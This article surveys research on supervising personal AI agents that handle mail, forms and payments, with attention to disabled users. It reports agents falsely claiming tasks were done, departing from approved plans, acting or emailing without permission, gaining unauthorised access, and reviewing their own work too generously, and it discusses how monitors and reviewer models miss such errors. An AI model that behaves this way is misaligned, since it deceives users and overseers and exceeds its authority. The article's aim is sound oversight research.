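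Poorly written approval requests make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a technical command but not what it would do to the files. Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this the most common remedy and the one with the worst long-term security, since every click permanently adds to what the agent may do without asking.

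These studies concern programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) instead had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, appointments and a trip to the airport. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

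Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant, including all seven that the participant had not requested. In the third, participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

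| Arrangement | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions carried out, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 40% | 2.8 |
| A model screens the actions | 46% | 3.2 |
| Set rules in advance | 67% | 4.2 |

The people who set their own rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent referred most decisions back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Some had said beforehand that the agent should never take certain actions, but when it later asked about those actions, they approved 24 out of 56. People felt about equally in control under all three arrangements.

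Not every approval was a mistake. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which they hadn't requested but may have welcomed. No real money or messages were at stake. The approval rates also compare slightly different sets of requests, because "allow" and "never" rules had already settled some of them. Still, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked both intrusions without interfering with any requested task, and only 10 of 35 people chose it. Choosing "ask" can be less cautious than it seems, because it puts off the decision until the user may be tired or in a hurry.

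Anthropic replaced most of the permission requests that programmers received with an automated check for dangerous actions. In October, it announced that the same approach would become the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans. Such a check may well stop an agent from deleting thousands of emails. But accepting a party invitation isn't dangerous, so the check wouldn't stop an agent from accepting one the user wants to decline. The agent still has to ask the user about preferences.

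### A simple model of asking

The illustrative model below uses invented values to compare acting with asking. Suppose the agent is filling in the man's benefit form and has to guess whether he can still cook. Costs are in pounds and include trouble as well as money.

- *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong: 0.1.
- *L* is the loss if the mistake stands: 400.
- *u* is the cost of putting it right in time: 5.
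- *c* is the cost of interrupting him with a question: 2.
- *d* is the chance that he notices a mistake in time if the agent simply acts.
- *r* is the chance that a question gets him to correct a wrong guess.

If the agent acts, there is a cost only when the guess is wrong. The user either notices and pays *u*, or doesn't notice and loses *L*:

**Cost of acting = p × [d × u + (1 − d) × L]**

If the agent asks, the interruption always costs something, and the loss follows when the guess is wrong and the question fails to bring out the correction:

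**Cost of asking = c + p × (1 − r) × L**

A careful checker might notice 80% of mistakes afterwards and correct 90% when asked. Someone who rarely notices might manage 10% and 20%.

| User | Acting | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| Careful checker (d = 0.8, r = 0.9) | 8.4 | 6 |
| Rarely notices (d = 0.1, r = 0.2) | about 36 | 34 |

Asking reduces the expected loss for both users by a little over 2, which is more than a quarter of the total for the careful checker but about a twentieth for the other user. An agent that asks this second user follows the confirmation rule but still leaves him with nearly all of the risk.

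Subtracting one formula from the other shows that asking is better when *c* is less than *p* × [(*r* − *d*) × *L* + *d* × *u*]. For large losses, the result depends mostly on *r* − *d*, which is how much more likely the person is to catch a mistake when asked than to find it later. That difference is 0.1 for both users, so asking saves them similar amounts. A question adds almost nothing if it shows the person only what they would have seen anyway.

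The second user's low value for *r* is still higher than the rate for Anthropic's testers, who caught only 13.6% of the planted commands. Yan's participants did better, refusing about 60% of the unrequested actions when they had to approve everything. The same person's rate could probably fall anywhere in this range, depending on the question and how many came before it.

The model assumes that users never notice a mistake that remains after the agent asks. If both users still had their usual chance of noticing it later, the loss from asking would be about 3 for the careful checker and about 31 for the other user. The agent also needs an estimate of *p*, and Terra's guesses in *EgoUseBench* suggest that agents may not know when they are guessing. A more serious problem is that the model counts only losses. Whether to go to his sister's party is the man's decision, and he may want to make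 it himself even if the agent can predict his answer, but the model gives the agent no reason to ask him in that case.

### Better ways to lower the risk

The model can also compare remedies for the person who rarely notices mistakes. Each row changes one value and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Acting | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 36 | 34 |
| Make interruptions cheaper (c from 2 to 0.5) | 36 | 32.5 |
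| Make undoing free (u from 5 to 0) | 36 | 34 |
| Give more chance to notice (d from 0.1 to 0.5) | 20 | 34 |
| Ask a better question (r from 0.2 to 0.6) | 36 | 18 |
| Limit the possible loss (L from 400 to 40) | 3.7 | 5.2 |

**Limits on authority** help most here because they don't depend on the user noticing anything. If the agent can lose no more than £40, it can act without asking the man. A separate card with £40 on it would work for shopping, and a mail connection without permission to delete would have protected Yue. The user has to set such limits in advance, since agents seldom ask about them. The bank or mail service should enforce them so that they don't depend on the agent's memory. Limits also rule out some useful tasks, since an agent with £40 cannot pay the rent. They don't help with the benefit form, where the loss comes from a wrong answer rather than from spending.

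**Questions that show real alternatives** raise *r*. "Submit form?" encourages the answer yes. The man is more likely to catch the mistake if the agent asks, "Last year you could cook a meal. Can you still do that, do you need help, or can you no longer do it?" Morae similarly collects flavours and ratings before it pauses. No alternative should be selected in advance, and the user should be able to give an answer that isn't on the list. For the party, the options might be "go", "say no" and "suggest something else", with Sunday lunch as an example of the third.

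**Grouping questions** reduces interruptions, but the table suggests that this matters little by itself. Grouping is more useful if it keeps people from approving out of habit. According to Anthropic, programmers rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison isn't clean, because plans are more open to disagreement than single commands, but it suggests that people do read when there is something to consider. A long plan would be too much for someone with a poor working memory. The man might do better with one short set of questions about the form, at a time of day when he is alert, and questions about the party on another day.

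**Delayed sending** gives the user more time to notice a message and stop it. The agent could write the reply to his sister at noon and hold it until the evening, keeping it visible with a button to cancel. Yan suggests a short countdown for actions that can be reversed. A few seconds would suit someone watching the screen, but the man may need until after supper. The delay helps only if he checks the message, the agent alerts him to it, or someone else sees it.

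**Undo** helps when it stays available long enough and people know about it. It looks worthless in the table because a person who doesn't notice a mistake won't undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether an action can be reversed, to help users decide which requests to check carefully. The man can remove an event from his calendar without anyone knowing. He can also withdraw an acceptance, but by then his sister may have bought the food.

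Agents could also learn narrower rules from the user's answers. Yan proposes that if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the agent could suggest a rule that lets it write to that person without asking, which the user would have to confirm. The agent would still ask about everyone else. Such a rule gives the agent much less freedom than "always allow", but the user should still see it again from time to time. Someone who has approved ten replies to his sister about the weather may not want the agent to answer her message about their mother's funeral.

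Finally, the agent has to know what to do if he doesn't answer. Delaying a payment to a stranger is usually safe, but he loses the claim if the benefit form isn't submitted by Friday. He could set an advance instruction, a rule made now for a time when he may be less able to decide. It might tell the agent to ask on Monday, ask again in a different way on Wednesday, and ring his sister on Thursday morning if he still hasn't answered the question about cooking.

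## Why do people miss an agent's mistakes?

Even an agent that asks good questions can get things wrong afterwards. The man's agent might ask whether he can still cook, record the right answer, and then tell him it has submitted the form when it hasn't. Nothing on his screen would look wrong, so he might find out only when the benefit stopped.

### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect. A case could count even if the task succeeded, but a poor result counted only if the agent's conduct had caused it.

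The researchers built a first set of categories from 120 posts, then used a language model to find categories they had missed and to label the whole collection. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The final scheme has 23 categories in seven groups. The examples in this table are invented to fit the man's inbox.

| Group | Share of failures | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | The agent works on the form for two hours and gets nowhere, or stops at page three. |
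| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | He asks for one line to his sister and it sends four paragraphs. |
| False accounts | 17.3% | It tells him the form has gone when it hasn't. |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | It pays the boiler invoice without asking. |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | It agrees that the invoice is genuine because he thinks so. |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | It attaches a hospital letter to an email to the boiler company. |
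| Meeting the measure and missing the point | 1.9% | It "clears" his inbox by archiving unread mail. |

Four of the 23 categories matter most for errands and mail. The first, false accounts of what the agent did, made up 10.3% of the failures. It includes false completion reports, in which an agent reports that a task is done when it was not done, or not done as asked. In one scenario that Mittal and colleagues based on users' posts, an agent reported that it had created one document and updated three others, but the new document was empty and the other three were unchanged.

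Departures from an agreed plan made up another 11.5%. In a second scenario, the agent's plan included a tool that the user could run later to delete old records, but the agent then ran a command that wiped the whole database. Approving a plan gives little protection if the agent does something else, and the user may stop watching because he has already approved the plan.

In 4.2% of the failures, the agent took a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a similar finding by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 had, in rare instances, sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. The last of the four categories, exposing information, made up 2.5% of the failures. One user described an agent that replied with other customers' names and reservation times.

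These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. People post about what annoys them, and most of the busiest communities were about programming. The language model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample, because the researchers had set it to avoid false alarms. Most importantly, people don't post about failures they never discover, such as when an agent sends a hospital letter to the wrong address and the recipient deletes it.

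Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about stopping and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so people now give them larger jobs. Larger jobs leave users with more to check.

### What people remember and what they notice

In July and August 2026, the same researchers surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. They first asked each person to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure, and those failures covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read short scenarios from five categories and said whether anything similar had happened to them. With this prompting, users reported failures in all 23 categories.

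How often people recalled a type of failure without prompting was almost unrelated to how many had experienced it (the correlation was −0.06). Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it at the start. A supporter who asks the man whether his agent has made any mistakes lately should therefore not rely on a "no". It is better to ask about a specific failure, such as "Has it ever told you it had sent something when it hadn't?"

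Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice. They tended to rate the more serious types as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. Acting without asking and giving false accounts of actions were among the serious, hard-to-notice types. People may judge a failure to be serious partly because it is hidden, so this correlation doesn't prove that hidden failures do more damage.

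People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had to imagine it. This may be because they had learned they could fix it. But people can only report the failures they noticed, so these ratings leave out the ones they missed. Only one of 14 participants said an agent had exposed information. Such leaks may be rare, or the people affected may seldom find out.

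The respondents were also very unlike the man with the inbox. Three-quarters were under 35, 77% worked in software engineering or research, and 60% had a postgraduate degree. They used agents almost every day, and many had software that lists every change to a file, which few people have for their household paperwork. The survey didn't cover disability, and it measured how noticeable people thought a failure was, not whether they caught one.

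### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues named it in the 1990s in research on pilots. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes how they divided its effects into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, the man overlooks a deadline because his morning brief left it out. In a commission error, the person abandons a correct judgement because the machine's output contradicts it. He thinks the boiler invoice looks odd, but pays it because the agent has listed it as due.

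In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that when a machine takes over routine work, the people who supervise it lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. They also have to watch something that rarely goes wrong, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

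People are more likely to miss an agent's mistakes when they are rare, because skipping a check usually does no harm. If an agent gets 97 of every 100 actions right, someone who checks them all will find nothing wrong about 32 times for each mistake, so skipping a check will usually seem to have been the right decision.

Newer experiments show that the bias persists with AI, though its strength varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

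*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Many of the nine had paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a stranger would reoffend. This is mildly encouraging for personal agents, since the man cares about his benefit and is the expert on his own cooking. But he is not an expert on the benefit rules, and his attention can easily lapse from one line of the form to the next.

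### Checking without finding

People can also miss an agent's mistakes when they check its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python six short coding tasks to do with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic test, so the problem was obvious. In the other two, it passed the test but contained a hidden error. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that the test covered only the basics.

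Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

Participants rarely missed mistakes through neglect. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check that the task didn't require. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a club member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent in general terms to check its work would not reveal it.

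In 23 cases participants made only general checks. In 40 they tested a particular risk in the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the hidden error. Participants misread that evidence in five cases, and in four others they understood the problem but didn't fix it. If the man makes only a general check, he could read his whole form twice and still approve a mistake. He would do better to pick out the answers that describe his abilities and ask whether each one was true this week.

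Knowing the subject seemed to help more than experience with agents. The six beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden errors and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups were small. People who often used agents did no better than people who seldom used them.

Participants may have become careless again very quickly after an obvious failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after such a failure, but only one of 11 when one correct job came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because the second group had only six people. If it holds more widely, people who catch an agent's mistake might check its work carefully only until it next gets something right.

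Feedback seems to have had a more useful effect. After three jobs, participants saw which of their solutions were correct, and their success with hidden errors then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Some of this improvement could be due to practice. The tasks were also short, with nothing at stake, and participants fixed 8% of the hidden errors in the hardest job and 75% in the easiest, so the overall rate of 39% can't be applied to household mail.

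### A developer that found out months later

AI developers miss mistakes too, even with full logs and specialist staff. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. On 18 July, a Claude model carrying out example tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticised the company for the delay.

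Anthropic may have spent some of those 11 weeks investigating the tip after finding it, so an earlier case is clearer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system in January during a security test. Anthropic identified the incident only after it came across more logs in August. It had already used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records for such incidents, but the search missed the set containing this one.

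### What a spot check can catch

Suppose the man's agent takes 240 actions a month, about eight a day, and gets 3% of them wrong, or about seven. He checks 24 actions at random and has an 80% chance of recognising each mistake among them. All these values are invented, and 80% is higher than the experiment with programmers suggests.

For any one action he checks, the chance that it is wrong and that he recognises this is 0.03 × 0.8, or 2.4%. The chance that he catches at least one mistake in the month is therefore:

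**1 − (1 − 0.03 × 0.8)²⁴ ≈ 0.44**

So he has a 44% chance of catching even one. On average his check finds 0.6 of the seven mistakes.

| Actions checked | Chance of recognising a mistake he looks at | Chance of catching at least one | Average share of mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 44% | 8% |
| 24 | 40% | 25% | 4% |
| 120 | 80% | 95% | 40% |
| 240 | 80% | Over 99% | 80% |

The user would have to check half of the agent's 240 actions to be fairly sure of catching one mistake, and with that much checking he might as well do some of the errands himself. Even if he checked all 240, there would be about a three-in-four chance that he would miss at least one mistake.

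He also learns very little from a check that finds no mistakes. If the agent made seven mistakes in the month, he would still find none of them 56% of the time. Even if it got 15% of its actions wrong, he would find no mistakes in about one month in 20. He could go a whole season without finding one and reasonably, but wrongly, decide that the agent no longer needs checking.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but they often come in groups. For example, an agent that has saved the wrong address for his sister will misdirect every message to her. A random check is then more likely to miss the whole group, although finding one mistake can lead him to the rest.

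### Records the agent did not write

There is little research on better methods. Mittal and colleagues looked for landmarks such as influential papers, surveys, test suites and workshops on their 23 types of failure. Only 20 of the 214 landmarks they found concerned agents working on a user's behalf. Most of the support for the remedies below therefore comes from other settings or from reasoning about how the errors arise.

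The simplest defence against a false completion report is to check another record, such as the mail service's folder of sent messages, the bank's list of payments or any receipt the benefits office issues. Once Anthropic had told them about the tip, the Philadelphia police found it in the website's own records and confirmed that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. One participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues also made a habit of reviewing the changes themselves "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

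The same case shows the limits of such records. The tip had been in the website's database since July, but it helped nobody until someone knew to look for it. A receipt also shows only that the form arrived, not that the answer about cooking was a year out of date. And if the agent can delete sent mail, the sent folder is no longer independent evidence, so the agent should have read-only access to these records.

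Few people will compare a bank statement with an agent's log every evening. Ordinary software could make the comparison and summarize the changes. For the form, the summary might read: "The office confirmed receipt at 2.10 pm. You changed one answer. The other 31 are the same as last year's, including your answer that you can cook a meal." The man can tell in seconds whether that last answer is still true.

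Mittal and colleagues argue that users of chronological logs have to work out which entries relate to their request. They recommend organizing the record by what the user asked for and supporting it with screenshots or short replays. They have not tested whether this helps people catch more mistakes, and screenshots don't help people who can't see them. A summary of changes also leaves out things the agent failed to do. If the agent overlooks a letter with a deadline, nothing changes, so the summary needs a second list of requests and deadlines that still have no result.

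### Choosing what to check

The man can get much more from the same 24 checks if he checks the actions where a mistake would matter most. Suppose that 24 of the month's 240 actions pay somebody, send something to a government office or commit him to something. If these go wrong as often as the rest, checking all of them gives him the same 44% chance of catching a mistake. He now catches 80% of the serious mistakes, compared with 8% when he checked at random, but he misses nearly all the trivial ones.

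Fixed rules should determine which of an agent's actions a user checks, because an agent that misjudges the importance of a letter will also fail to flag it for review. The user might check every payment above £20, every form and every first message to a new recipient. A reply to his sister matches none of these rules, so he would have to add her by name. A few random checks are still worth keeping, since they can catch kinds of mistakes the rules don't cover.

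How the man checks also matters. In a review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing, which has people decide before they see the machine's recommendation, reduces over-reliance. The man could say aloud what he thinks he owes before opening the payment request. Explanations are less dependable. According to the same review, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the agent shows the date of the supposed boiler service beside his calendar for that day, he has something he can check, whereas a paragraph on why the invoice is probably genuine might only persuade him.

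### A second model and its blind spots

Another AI model can read all 240 actions without getting tired, and Anthropic's automated check stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did. After the missed incident, Anthropic ran a broader search, scanning about 481 million records for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. No team of people could have read that much, but the missed incident shows that a model can't find mistakes in records it never receives.

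The reviewer should not be the assistant that did the work. In one scenario from Mittal and colleagues, a user asked a coding assistant to review its own code, and it found no real problems. A different model found three faults on its first attempt. This is one anecdote, but the researchers treat overgenerous self-assessment as a separate category of failure.

Even a different model may repeat the first model's mistake if both lack the same fact. If the man's accounts contain no record that he has stopped cooking, the second model is as likely to accept last year's answer as the first was. Two models trained on similar text may also misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, especially if they come from the same developer.

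A second model that reviews the first one's work may also accept its false claims. *Source-Dependent Deference* tested AI agents that had correctly answered a question about a medical image and then received a false finding. They abandoned the right answer far more often when the finding was written in prose and attributed to a radiologist than when it came from a software tool. An agent's confident report that it completed an errand is also prose, so a reviewer that relies on the report may accept it even when it is false. The reviewer should work from the user's original request and the records of the bank or mail service.

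Narrow instructions can also keep an AI reviewer from reporting a problem. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when instructed to focus on something else, leave out a safety-critical signal they would otherwise report. A reviewer told to check that a payment matches the invoice might confirm that both are for £180 and not mention that the company doesn't exist.

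A second model helps much less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it independently caught 80% of the month's seven errors, between one and two would remain. If half the errors came from something both models got wrong, about four would remain. The reviewer will also raise false alarms, and each one takes some of the man's attention. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason why people stop using an aid.

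### Planting errors on purpose

The man cannot know whether he catches 80% of mistakes or 20%, because he never learns about those he missed. Planted errors would let him measure the share he catches. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands and the study by Dissanayake and colleagues both used them, and airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans for the same purpose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also treats the quality of oversight as measurable. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a home.

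In a home version, the man might agree that at some point in the next month his sister will put ten mistakes into practice copies of the agent's drafts and reports. Nobody can send these copies. The mistakes might include a wrong date, a wrong recipient, an old answer on a form and a report that a task is finished when it isn't. She keeps a list of the mistakes, shows him the results the same week and deletes the copies.

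Suppose he finds four of the ten planted errors. His best estimate of his detection rate is 40%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. He can also use the result to estimate how many real mistakes he missed. If he found two in the same period, and real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were probably about five, so he missed about three. Software testers have long used this method to estimate how many faults remain in a program.

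The test probably makes him look better at catching errors than he is. He knows errors are coming, and the ten planted ones more than double the number he would normally see in a month, so he is likely to be more alert than usual. Spreading them over several months would be more realistic but would take longer to give a useful result.

If he might forget that he consented to the test, he could come across a planted error and conclude that the agent, or his own mind, was failing. His sister should remind him that he agreed to it, and stop if it upsets him. They should also agree beforehand that nobody will use his score as evidence that he can't manage his affairs, because it depends as much on the layout of the summary and the number of checks as on him. If he finds only one or two of the ten planted errors, they could simplify the summary and test again, lower the agent's spending limit,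 or arrange for someone else to check the forms.

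## What changes when the user cannot see, read or judge the result?

A summary of changes helps only someone who can read it, understand it and recognise what is wrong. Suppose an agent has copied last year's answer onto a benefit form, so the form wrongly says the claimant can cook a meal. A blind claimant can't see that line but would know it was false if they heard it. A claimant with aphasia, a difficulty with language that often follows a stroke, might hear every word and still be unsure what the sentence means. Some people with brain injuries or dementia would read the line, understand it and agree with it, because they believe they still cook.

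Reading the form aloud would solve the problem for the blind claimant, but it may do little for the person with aphasia and nothing for someone who thinks the answer is true. One person can face all three obstacles, since a stroke can affect sight, language and self-awareness at once. Most studies of agents and disability seem to concern sight loss, so the evidence on the other two obstacles comes mainly from studies of simpler technology and of errands that people ran without AI.

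### When the agent reports that it has finished

Before they built Morae, which pauses when a request is ambiguous, Peng and colleagues had four blind or low-vision people who had never used a browser agent try an ordinary one for a week. The participants gave it 576 instructions that the websites could carry out, and the agent reported completing 484. Two annotators checked the screenshots and logs and found that it had completed only 189 of those 484 correctly (39%).

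In 113 of the other 295 tasks, the agent failed, for example by putting the "cheapest" item in the basket without first sorting the list by price. The remaining 182 tasks were ambiguous. In 107 of them, the user left out something the website needed, such as the travel dates, and the agent left the field empty or kept the default. In the other 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one.

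Counting every ambiguous task as wrong is strict, because some users may have been happy with the agent's choices. But even if all 182 ambiguous tasks had turned out well, nearly a quarter of the agent's completion reports would still have been false.

The researchers then discussed six tasks with each person, three of which had involved an ambiguity. In 95% of the ambiguous cases, participants had not realised that there were other options. One participant said, "Without this interview I wouldn't know there were several choices." The 95% figure comes from about a dozen cases and four people, so it is only a rough guide to how common the problem is. The agent kept a written history of its steps, but the history rarely made clear whether a step had worked.

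Participants still thought the agent made them more efficient. They completed 40% of the chosen tasks with the agent and 25% with only a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud or sends its contents to a braille display. Each task took them 42 seconds with the agent and 217 without it. Many websites work so badly with screen readers that even an unreliable agent can be an improvement, so telling blind people to avoid them until the agents are reliable would also have drawbacks.

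### Three weeks with a more capable model

That agent ran on GPT-4, which is now very old. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied a stronger model for longer. Eight blind people used it on their own computers for three weeks, through an interface that let them give commands and review the agent's actions with a screen reader. They issued 1,258 commands in 12 Windows programs, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote.

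GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands. It partly completed another 34%, getting through about two-thirds of the necessary steps on average before it went wrong. For someone who can't see the screen, a partly finished task may be worse than one that never started, because the document has changed and they have to find out how. Four other models later tested on the same commands completed between 37.9% and 48.5%.

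The table shows the main ways in which GPT-5 failed. One command could involve several of them.

| What went wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to use a control that wasn't there | 24.6% of unsuccessful commands | It looked for document protection under the wrong tab. |
| Missed an option behind a menu or dialog | 21.4% of unsuccessful commands | Asked for a 15-by-15 table, it stopped at the small grid on screen. |
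| Followed a familiar procedure that didn't fit | 17.1% of unsuccessful commands | It used steps from Word in OneNote. |
| Fell back on a common setting | 11.4% of unsuccessful commands | It chose normal margins when the user wanted custom ones. |
| Lost part of the request | 20.6% of partly completed commands | It changed the font but not the size. |
| Didn't stop at the right point | 17.6% of partly completed commands | It kept adding new sheets to a workbook. |

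Some of these failures would be very hard to notice by ear. In one task, the agent opened the export menu and selected PDF but never pressed Save. In another, it reported that Word had no option for custom margins. A sighted user could open the menu and find the option, but a blind user who didn't already know about it would have little reason to doubt the agent.

Some participants never used the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents, and some stopped delegating a type of task after the agent had repeatedly failed at it. The success rate therefore covers only the tasks they were willing to delegate. They probably would not have delegated the benefit form or the invoice.

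In interviews, participants asked for explanation as much as for automation. They wanted the agent to describe a chart, a menu or the layout of a document so they could decide what to do next. One said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me." When they got stuck, they wanted to know where they were and what options they had. They also wanted the agent to state its plan and ask before it deleted files, changed settings or handled sensitive information. The agent has to explain an action before asking for approval, because the request means little to someone who can't inspect what they are approving.

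The study covered eight English speakers using desktop programs, not websites. Models released since GPT-5, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, would probably complete more of the commands. But the remaining failures would not necessarily be easier to notice, and people tend to check less when failures are rare.

### Checking by touch, by sound and against a second source

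Blind people have years of practice checking AI that describes images or reads print. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind Americans about how they do it. One shook cans to tell beans from corn by the sound. When an app described a package as possibly ice pops, another could feel that it was corn on the cob. Many tried an app on familiar things first. One tested an app in a bar they knew well, and it listed brands the bar didn't sell.

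One participant had an app read out their office phone's extension number so they could give it to their family for emergencies. When they rang the number to check it, they got through to the school counsellor. Ringing the number was a particularly good check because the result did not depend on any AI's description.

Errands seldom produce anything a user can check by touch, but many have effects the user can check without relying on the agent. Someone who has asked an agent to book a table can ring the restaurant. They can also open the sent message and have a screen reader speak it. The screen reader reads out the message's actual text, whereas an agent that describes the message from its own record may repeat its own mistake. For the same reason, a spoken read-back of a form should come from the form itself.

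Participants also compared one app with another, with mixed results. When one app called an object a clock and another called it a hat, the user didn't know whether it was either. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested a more systematic comparison with 15 blind or low-vision people, who were asked to point out claims that might be unreliable. For some images, participants got a single AI description. For others, they got either a list of nine descriptions from three models or a version that showed where the nine agreed and disagreed.

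Participants pointed out an average of 0.53 claims per image with one description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the version that set out the differences. Between the first and last of these, their unjustified objections to factual claims rose from 5 to 13 in total, but their justified objections rose from 18 to 91, so the unjustified share fell from 22% to about 13%. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred seeing variations to a single description.

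When participants had only one description of an image, they had to judge it by its style. One trusted the description of a bar chart because it never said "perhaps", although it was among those with the most factual errors. Participants given nine descriptions looked almost entirely for disagreements between them. This sometimes misled them. For example, one participant doubted a correct figure for Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it. The researchers had chosen difficult images and told people to look for problems, so comparing descriptions would probably help less in daily life.

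*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes an earlier system, ImageExplorer, which let blind people explore an image by touch in several layers. Its users became more sceptical of AI errors than people who only read captions.

Disabled users may overestimate how accurate image descriptions are. Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,735 American AI users for *The AI Quagmire*. Among those who used AI image descriptions, 56% of disabled people called them "mostly accurate", compared with 46% of people without disabilities. The pattern reversed for captions, at about 51% and 59%. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people can detect errors more easily in captions than in image descriptions. One possible reason is that a misheard word often makes a caption nonsensical, while a description with a wrong detail still reads well. But the survey measured opinions, not accuracy,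 and the two groups may have used the tools for different things.

One respondent asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and it told them to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Anyone holding the tube could tell this was wrong. If it had been a bottle of tablets, someone might have followed the incorrect directions.

Consulting a second source can also reduce users' privacy. In the survey, about 60% of blind and low-vision users of image descriptions would prefer AI to a person for reading sensitive information to them if the tool neither saved nor shared the image. Only 16% would if the tool shared the image with a technology company. Someone who sends a benefit letter to three companies' models to compare their answers shares it with three companies instead of one.

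### When the words are the obstacle

People with dyslexia read and spell slowly or inaccurately, but can usually understand the same text when they hear it. Having a draft read aloud may therefore be enough for them to check it. *TwIPS* (2024) mentions LaMPost, a browser plugin that uses a language model to help dyslexic people write and revise emails.

Aphasia is more difficult because it can affect both what a person understands and what they manage to say. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025), people with aphasia tried an AI tool that checked whole sentences and offered alternatives. One asked for a link so he could use it every day. But people with aphasia often say a word related to the one they mean, and the tool could not reliably detect this. Its suggestions could also mislead even when they were correct. For instance, "feel" might make a reader think of falling, which could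 lead people to send an ambulance.

This kind of slip is more serious with an agent because the agent acts on the word. If a woman types "Saturday" when she means "Sunday", a checker will find no error, and the agent will book a Saturday train. Reading the sentence back may not help if she has trouble telling the two words apart. She is more likely to notice the mistake if the agent shows her the day on a calendar, next to the lunch she is travelling to.

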